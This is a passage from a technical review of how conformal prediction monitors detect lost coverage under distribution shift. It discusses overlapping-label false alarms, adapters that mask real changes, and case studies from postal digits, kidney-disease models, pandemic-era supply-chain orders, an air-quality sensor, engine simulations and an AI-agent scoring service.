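Monitors that use labels don't need these assumptions about unseen errors, but the way the labels arrive can itself cause alarms. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) studies models that forecast the next 96 values of a series at every step. Each label is the full list of 96 true values. If the steps are hours, the forecast at hour 1 covers hours 2 to 97 and the forecast at hour 2 covers hours 3 to 98, so their labels share 95 of their 96 values.

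The first experiment simulated errors with no harmful change. The score was the sum of the 96 squared errors, scaled by their true variance. The experiment had two versions that differed only in how the errors were generated. In one, every forecast had 96 fresh errors. In the other, the labels came from one long sequence, so successive labels overlapped. A conformal test martingale with an alarm threshold of 20 measured the evidence against exchangeability.

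| Source of the scores | Runs with an alarm, fresh errors | Runs with an alarm, overlapping labels |
|---|---|---|
| The true error distribution | 2 or 3 of 60 | 58 or 59 of 60 |
| A model that learns during the run | 1 or 2 of 60 | 54 or 55 of 60 |

Each run had 20,000 steps, and the counts vary slightly with the random numbers used to break ties. If the scores were exchangeable, at most 3 in 60 runs would have an alarm on average, by Ville's inequality.

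The overlap causes alarms because one unusually large error stays in the sum for 96 steps. Scores $k$ steps apart share $96-k$ errors, so their correlation is

$$\frac{96-k}{96}$$

up to a distance of 96 steps, and zero beyond that. Neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.99. In an exchangeable sequence, every pair of scores must have the same correlation, whatever the distance between them, so overlapping scores cannot be exchangeable.

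A high score is therefore usually followed by more high scores, which produce a run of small p-values. The martingale in these experiments splits its money across 19 bets that all gain from small p-values, so five p-values of 0.05 in a row would raise its wealth from 1 to about 36. Such runs are common when labels overlap. If the p-values were independent, the chance that five given values are all 0.05 or less would be about 3 in 10 million.

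These alarms are correct in that the scores aren't exchangeable. But the errors have the same distribution throughout the simulation, so a margin calibrated on a long record would keep its average coverage, and an operator would be wrong to take the alarm as a sign of lost coverage.

Using only every 96th forecast removes the overlap. Han and colleagues tested this with scores based on the true error distribution, and the martingale raised an alarm in 0.9% of the resulting sequences. It raised one in 73.5% of sequences with the same number of consecutive scores, so testing fewer scores does not fully explain the improvement. They prove that this spacing restores the false-alarm guarantee for scores based on the true error distribution. The alarm rate also fell, to 0.3%, for a model that learns during the run, but they have no proof for that case.

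The drawback is that the test is much slower. With hourly data, the monitor gets one score every four days. Collecting the 67 labels given earlier as the benchmark for detecting a fall in coverage from 90% to 80% would then take about nine months.

### Alarms on five public streams

Han and colleagues also ran monitors on real data, using two records of transformer oil temperature and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. Three fixed, pretrained models, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, made the forecasts. A small adapter corrected these forecasts as new labels arrived, and the martingale monitored the adapter's errors. The experiments measured alarms and forecast errors, but not the coverage of prediction intervals.

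All 135 runs with three versions of the monitor produced between 18 and 1,340 alarms each, even though no change had been inserted. Raising the threshold from 20 to 100 million hardly helped in a further test, where a martingale that never restarts still raised an alarm in 80 of 90 runs.

Some of these alarms may have been justified, because real records contain changes that nobody had marked. But overlap clearly contributed. When the martingale used only every 96th score, it raised alarms in about 3% to 4% of sequences, compared with 63% to 67% when it used the same number of consecutive scores. Alarms remained more frequent on the weather data, occurring in 13% to 19% of the spaced sequences.

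Dependence can also arise without overlap. Han and colleagues scored one forecast distance at a time, such as only the value 10 steps ahead, so successive labels shared no values. Between 21 and 90 of 90 runs still raised an alarm, depending on the distance. The errors of the three forecasting models without any adapter also caused alarms, in 45 of 45 runs with a fixed error scale and in 39 of 45 with a scale that followed recent errors. Forecast errors in real series often persist. For example, a model that underestimates electricity demand on the first day of a heat wave may do so again on the second.

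### When a model learns from the errors it is monitored on

A monitor can raise false alarms simply because the adapter is still learning. In another simulation without change, Han and colleagues let the adapter estimate the size of the forecast noise as it ran. While the estimate was still improving, the average score rose slowly from about 90 to 96, so each new score tended to exceed the earlier ones, and the monitor raised alarms in all 60 runs. When they held the noise estimate fixed, it raised alarms in 1 to 3 of 60. Waiting longer before starting the monitor removed all the alarms. On the real streams, however, fixing the noise estimate made no difference, so the alarms there had other causes.

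Learning can also hide a real change from a monitor. Han and colleagues inserted a lasting change into the streams and separately monitored the errors of the adapter and of the original forecasting model. The adapter adjusted within 96 steps, and its errors returned to normal before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. The monitor raised no alarm in any of 45 runs during the first 960 steps after the change. The original model can't adjust, so its scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their usual level for at least 2,000 steps. When applied to the original model's errors, the same monitor raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the 45 matching runs without the change.

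Given more time, a detector that used every 96th score raised an alarm in 43 of 45 runs with the change, but also in 8 of 45 runs without it. Han and colleagues note that this detector's false-alarm guarantee is also unjustified because the scores are dependent.

Whether a missing alarm is a failure depends on what the operator wants to know. If the adapter has fully adjusted, its forecasts are as good as before and an alarm about their quality would be a nuisance, as in Hallberg Szabadváry's simulation of a change that conformal p-values cannot show. But an operator may also need to know that the series has changed, for example because other models rely on it. Operators can find out both by monitoring the errors of the original model and the adapter. They can also check whether the adapter improves accuracy. When given feedback that would be available in practice, the adapter was less accurate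 than the unchanged forecasting model in 29 of 30 comparisons.

An unnecessary alarm can make forecasts less accurate if it triggers an automatic response. In these experiments, an alarm made the adapter give much more weight to new data. During a three-step disturbance in the weather record, this made the errors of two of the three forecasting models grow without limit. The third model's average squared error over the whole record was between 2.57 and 3.06, compared with 0.36 for an adapter without a monitor. These results came from runs in which the adapter received all 96 true values immediately, which is impossible in practice. With a realistic delay, errors grew without limit in 2 of 450 runs instead of 60, but on the weather record the monitored adapter was still less accurate than one without a monitor.

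### From detection rates to reliable alarms

An experiment with chosen shifts can measure how often a monitor detects them but not how often such shifts occur after deployment, and the reliability of an alarm depends on both. In the experiments by Amoukou and colleagues with four datasets, about 41% of the shifts were harmful, the monitor detected 83% of these, and 11% of its alarms were false. Applied to all the shifts together, these figures imply that it raised an alarm for about 7% of the harmless ones. The table shows how the monitor would perform on 1,000 shifts if the 83% and 7% rates stayed the same but harmful shifts were rarer.

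| Harmful shifts | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 340 | 42 | 11% |
| 5% | 42 | 68 | 62% |
| 1% | 8 | 70 | 89% |

The detection rate also depends on which shifts researchers test. They often create shifts by rearranging labelled data, for example by holding back some breeds of cat or some kinds of patient and introducing them later. This changes the inputs but leaves each case's label unchanged, which favours monitors that work from inputs and confidence. Rearranging old hospital records, for example, cannot show how a monitor would respond to a new discharge policy.

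## What happened on recorded data and in systems in use

Some datasets contain changes that researchers did not introduce, such as a pandemic disrupting a company's orders or a sensor calibrated in summer running through the winter. Such changes can also alter the relation between inputs and labels. Almost all the evidence from these datasets comes from old records that already had all their labels when researchers measured coverage. An operator working when the data was recorded would have had fewer labels, or none.

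### Postal digits

Shafer and Vovk applied conformal prediction with a 95% target to the handwritten postal digits from the earlier martingale example. They predicted each digit using all the earlier images and their labels. When they shuffled the images first, 5.1% of the prediction sets missed the true digit. In the original order, the miss rate was 5.2% for the first 7,291 digits and 8.4% for the last 2,007, which differ systematically from the rest.

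Much of this loss was visible before the labels arrived. Of the 169 misses among the last 2,007 digits, 142 were empty sets, which are always wrong. The share of empty sets had risen from 3.6% to 7.1%, so coverage could be at most 92.9%, whatever the true digits were. The two-worlds argument includes this exception for classification. About 1.5% of the sets with a single label were wrong in each part of the data.

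An operator who counted misses would need about 290 labels on average to detect the change, by the earlier delay formula with a threshold of 20. Shafer and Vovk add that whether an error rate of 8% instead of 5% is acceptable depends on the application.

### Kidney-disease models in a second hospital

In the preprint *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models for chronic kidney disease on 279 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, and calibrated their 90% prediction sets on 60 more. The table shows coverage on 61 other patients from Vellore and on 97 from a hospital in Boston.

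| Model | Coverage in Vellore | Coverage in Boston | Empty sets in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 24% | 0% |
| Random forest | 97% | 21% | 20% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 97% | 23% | 53% |
| Support vector machine | 92% | 22% | 6% |
| Naive Bayes | 98% | 25% | 1% |

All five models failed about equally badly, but the failure was much easier to see in some models' outputs than in others. More than half of the boosted trees' sets were empty, so an operator could have known without any labels that coverage was below 50%. Logistic regression gave every Boston patient exactly one label, which made it look confident and useful. The label was right for 23 of the 97 patients, the same number who had the disease, which suggests that the model predicted the disease for everyone. The support vector machine was even more misleading, because its share of empty sets was slightly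 lower in Boston than in Vellore.

The Boston records lacked seven of the 24 inputs, and Eniolade filled them with typical values from Vellore. The missing inputs were a plainer warning, since an operator could notice them without a statistical test. The share of patients with the disease also differed, at 62.5% in Vellore and 23.7% in Boston, but an operator would need labels to measure that directly.

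Eniolade describes the Boston comparison as a stress test, not an estimate of how the models would perform in a clinic. The 97 patients come from a small public sample published for trying out software. The study also used a formula based on a blood test to label the Boston patients, so part of the loss may come from a different definition of the disease.

Eniolade attributes the low coverage of logistic regression in Vellore to the model's inaccurate probabilities, but inaccurate probabilities do not lower average coverage under exchangeability. With so few patients for calibration and testing, chance alone would produce coverage of 80% or lower about one time in twenty.

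### Eight predictions about orders during the pandemic

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, also a preprint, Lee (2026) used supply-chain records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each of eight tasks was to predict one detail of an order, such as its payment terms. Lee trained the models on data from before February 2020 and calibrated 90% prediction sets on the earlier half of the records from February to July. The table shows coverage on the later half of the February-to-July records and on orders after July, averaged over 50 training runs that differed only in their random seeds.

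| What the model predicts | Possible labels | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Model's average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | Fell |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | Fell |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | Fell |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | Rose |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | Rose |
| Delivery terms of an item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | Not reported |
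| Delivery terms of an order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | Rose |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | Rose slightly |

For most tasks, an operator who checked coverage in the first months of the pandemic would have found it near or above the target. The operator could not have used labels from that period to predict what would happen after July.

Lee compared the old and new inputs using three standard methods: a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, a classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones, and the population stability index, which banks use to monitor credit scores. All three flagged all eight tasks, but none had a rank correlation above 0.19 with the loss of coverage.

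This correlation is weak evidence. With only eight tasks, a measured value of 0.19 is compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.8. The classifier was also right more than 99.9% of the time in every task, so its accuracy could hardly vary with the damage. Lee counted any stability index above 0.002 as a change, although the conventional threshold is 0.1.

Five of the tasks concern whole orders, and each has 88,942 test cases, so they appear to use the same orders. An alarm about those orders would apply equally to the sales office task, where coverage stayed at 99.9%, and the sales group task, where it fell to 12.4%. For the shipping point task, coverage also depended on the random numbers used in training. Average coverage was 72.7%, but the median was 89.9%, because most of the 50 models stayed near the target while a few fell far below it. Comparing old and new inputs could not show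 which models had failed, because all 50 received the same inputs.

Monitoring the models' confidence would have given false reassurance in the three worst tasks. Lee measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many labels. Entropy fell in exactly those three tasks, so the models became more confident as their coverage fell sharply. Methods that estimate accuracy from confidence, such as that of Garg and colleagues, assume that confidence falls when accuracy does.

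For two of these three tasks, the most important input was the sales document number, and almost none of the numbers in the training data reappeared in the test data. Such an input would let a classifier separate almost any two periods, whether or not anything harmful had happened. It could also help explain why the models were confidently wrong, but it is probably not the only cause, because coverage fell by at most 2 points in every task in a comparison that used only data from 2018 and 2019, when new orders presumably also had new numbers.

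Lee proposes checking, before deployment, how much a model depends on its most important input. The check uses SHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the inputs, and counts a model as vulnerable if one input has more than 40% of the total importance. The top input's share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage across the eight tasks. The threshold flagged all three of the worst tasks, but also the sales office, where nothing went wrong.

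The evidence for this check is still thin. Lee chose the threshold from the same eight tasks, and the number of possible labels predicted the loss almost as well, with a correlation of 0.74. On eight other datasets, four of which contained no real shift, the threshold correctly flagged one model that lost 82 points of coverage but missed another that lost 16 points on average. The relationship was much weaker for random forests and neural networks than for boosted trees. The check also doesn't detect whether a shift has happened, because it only estimates how badly a future shift could hurt a model.

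By the earlier formula, a monitor with a 90% target would need about three labels to detect the worst failures, where coverage was 14% or 22%. It would need about 650 for the delivery terms of an order, where coverage was 87%. Repairing the prediction sets was harder. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the error level after each label, raised coverage for the sales group by 72 points, but the sets then contained between 74% and 89% of the 459 possible labels.

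### A sensor in winter and engines with a new fault

The preprint *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods with a 95% target on seven datasets. Only one of the datasets records equipment operating in the field over time. It covers March 2004 to April 2005, when an inexpensive air-quality sensor stood next to a certified analyser on a road in an Italian city. The models predicted the analyser's carbon monoxide reading from the sensor's signals, temperature and humidity.

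Lawal and colleagues trained and calibrated the models on data from before 1 December and applied them to the following months. One conformal method, which adjusts a band predicted by boosted trees, had covered at least 93% of held-out hours from the earlier period. From December to March, its monthly coverage was between 86% and 93%. Coverage fell within the first weeks and stayed low, so tests on data from before December would not have revealed the problem.

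Checking each input separately would have shown little, because at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range of any one input. But the combinations of readings had changed, and the effective sample size in weighted conformal prediction fell from 579 to 33. This is the number of equally weighted calibration cases that would be as informative as the weighted ones. The weighted method returned infinite intervals for 68% of the winter hours and for none of the earlier ones. In the remaining winter hours, its intervals contained the true value 95% of the time.

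The inputs therefore gave a warning, although they could not show how much coverage had fallen. Lawal and colleagues point out that cold weather and ageing can change how the sensor responds to the gas, which no weighting of the inputs can correct. The good coverage in the remaining hours was therefore fortunate and not guaranteed.

If errors in successive hours were independent, an operator would need about 50 hourly labels (two days) to detect coverage of 86% and about 800 (a month) to detect 93%. Errors in neighbouring hours are usually similar, so the real delay would probably be longer. The size of the errors may give an earlier signal. Across the benchmark, methods whose average errors grew more also tended to lose more coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Both checks require the analyser, the expensive instrument that the sensor is supposed to replace.

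Coverage loss is less clear in the engine data, which come from a simulator, so the change did not arise in the field. Lawal and colleagues trained models to predict how many more cycles a jet engine would last, using engines with a failing compressor, and applied them to engines in which the fan could fail as well. Split conformal prediction still covered 94% of cases, just below its target, while coverage for the other methods that always give an interval ranged from 53% to 99%. The effective sample size did not reveal the change; it rose slightly, from 344 to 367. However, the weighted method abstained on 37% of the new cases, compared with none before.

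A mistake in calibration reduced the coverage of split conformal prediction more than the new fault did. Each engine contributes one row of data per cycle. When Lawal and colleagues divided the rows at random, the calibration set included rows from engines used to train the model. Those rows are easier to predict, so the calibration errors were too small. Coverage on new engines with the same fault fell from 96% to 90%, and in the range of remaining life with the worst coverage, it fell from 90% to 78%. The intervals were also about a quarter narrower, which made them look better.

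The calibration rows and the new engines in that experiment were not exchangeable from the start. Nothing had changed between calibration and deployment, so searching for a later change in the inputs would not reveal the cause. Lawal and colleagues recommend splitting such data by engine, sensor or structure instead of by row.

Simple input checks worked well on five other datasets, where Lawal and colleagues deliberately tested the models outside their training range, for example on concrete older than 28 days and ships faster than 21 knots. An operator can see at once that such cases are new, and a warning would have been justified, because the methods that always answer covered the true value in only 46% of cases on average. The weighted method abstained on 98% of these cases, but the answers it did give were not always reliable. For concrete, it answered only about eight cases in each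 run and covered the true value in 67% of them.

Abstention is a poor sign of lost coverage in small datasets. In a milder version of the experiment, where the old and new inputs overlapped, the weighted method abstained on 76% of cases in a dataset of 308 yacht hull tests, but it also abstained on 31% when there was no shift. More accurate weights did not help. Across six datasets, the method abstained on an average of 28% of cases with the exact density ratio and 26% with estimated weights. An infinite interval means there are too few comparable calibration cases, which can happen whether or not the ordinary intervals still have the intended coverage.

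### A service that scores AI agents

The workshop paper *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) describes AgentPulse, a system that scores 50 AI agents every hour based on benchmark results, downloads, online comments and development activity. It also forecasts each score up to three days ahead, with intervals that should contain the later score 80% of the time.

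The service itself later calculates the score used as the label, so the label always arrives, and within days. Few operators have such good conditions for monitoring. Average coverage for forecasts one day ahead was 80.4%, but it was 64.6% for the 15 agents on which online sources disagreed most. When Gao and colleagues calibrated these agents separately, their coverage rose to 80.4% and their intervals became 22% wider.

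These figures are slightly inconsistent. If 15 agents averaged 64.6% and the other 35 about 80%, as the paper also reports, the overall average would be about 75%. The paper also gives two counts of the agents with coverage below 75%, five and eleven. The exact size of the loss among the 15 agents is therefore uncertain.

Coverage of the fixed-width intervals also fell after new agent versions were released. After one release, adaptive conformal inference widened the intervals by 35% within six hours and narrowed them again over the next two days. Gao and colleagues found that coverage also dropped at weekends and during holidays, when people post fewer comments. An operator can anticipate weekends from a calendar and learn about releases from announcements. Gao and colleagues did not test whether a monitor could have detected these changes by itself, and they leave continuous statistical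 monitoring to future work.

### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

These results could make failures look more common than they are. None of the researchers drew a random sample of deployed systems. Shafer and Vovk used the postal digits because they were well known not to be exchangeable, and Eniolade chose a second hospital that differed greatly from the first. Lee reports every task in the supply-chain benchmark, including the one that lost no coverage, but split the data around a pandemic. Researchers and journals are also more likely to publish a collapse in coverage than a year of uneventful monitoring.

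There is also an opposite bias, toward undercounting failures, because a loss of coverage leaves no record to publish if nobody collects labels. The cases above are known only because someone had the true labels afterwards. None of the studies estimates how many deployed systems lose coverage unnoticed. To find out, researchers would have to choose systems at random and obtain labels for each, including those whose operators see no reason to check.

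### What software tells its users

According to *Exchangeability Testing*, a user guide for the MAPIE software library, a test that finds no violation does not prove that the data are exchangeable. The developers advise users to combine several tests with their own knowledge of the data and to keep monitoring after a test has passed. If a test finds a violation, they recommend looking for the cause, retraining or recalibrating if appropriate, and testing again on representative data.

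The developers also warn users not to shuffle data before testing, because shuffling destroys the evidence of a change. The shuffled postal digits had almost exactly the promised error rate. Dividing data at random into calibration and test sets has the same effect, and Lawal and colleagues note that earlier comparisons of interval methods used random divisions. In their benchmark, every conformal method had at least 94.6% coverage on every dataset after a random division. Under the most severe shifts, average coverage for the three conformal methods that always give an interval was between 48% and 75%.

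One passage in MAPIE's theory page *Exchangeability Tests* is less careful. It describes permutation tests, which shuffle the data many times and check whether some pattern, such as a trend in the errors, is stronger in the real order than in the shuffled ones. Users can stop early if a running measure of the evidence becomes very small. The developers call this strong evidence for exchangeability, but it shows only that the tested pattern is absent. A test for a trend could easily miss errors that grow every weekend and shrink again on Monday.

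The developers state that tests in production can use labels that arrive late and cover only some of the cases, provided that the labelled batch is representative. For example, they suggest labelling a sample of cases every month for the miss-rate test of Podkopaev and Ramdas.

How quickly an operator can detect a loss of coverage depends on its size. With 50 random labels a month, the earlier formula implies that an operator would detect the failures of the kidney models and the three worst supply-chain models in the first month. Detecting a loss like the one in the postal digits would take about six months, and detecting a fall from 90% to 87% would take about 13. Online tests of exchangeability also involve a waiting period, because their developers recommend ignoring the initial results, typically for 50 to 500 observations, or one to ten months at 50 labels a month.
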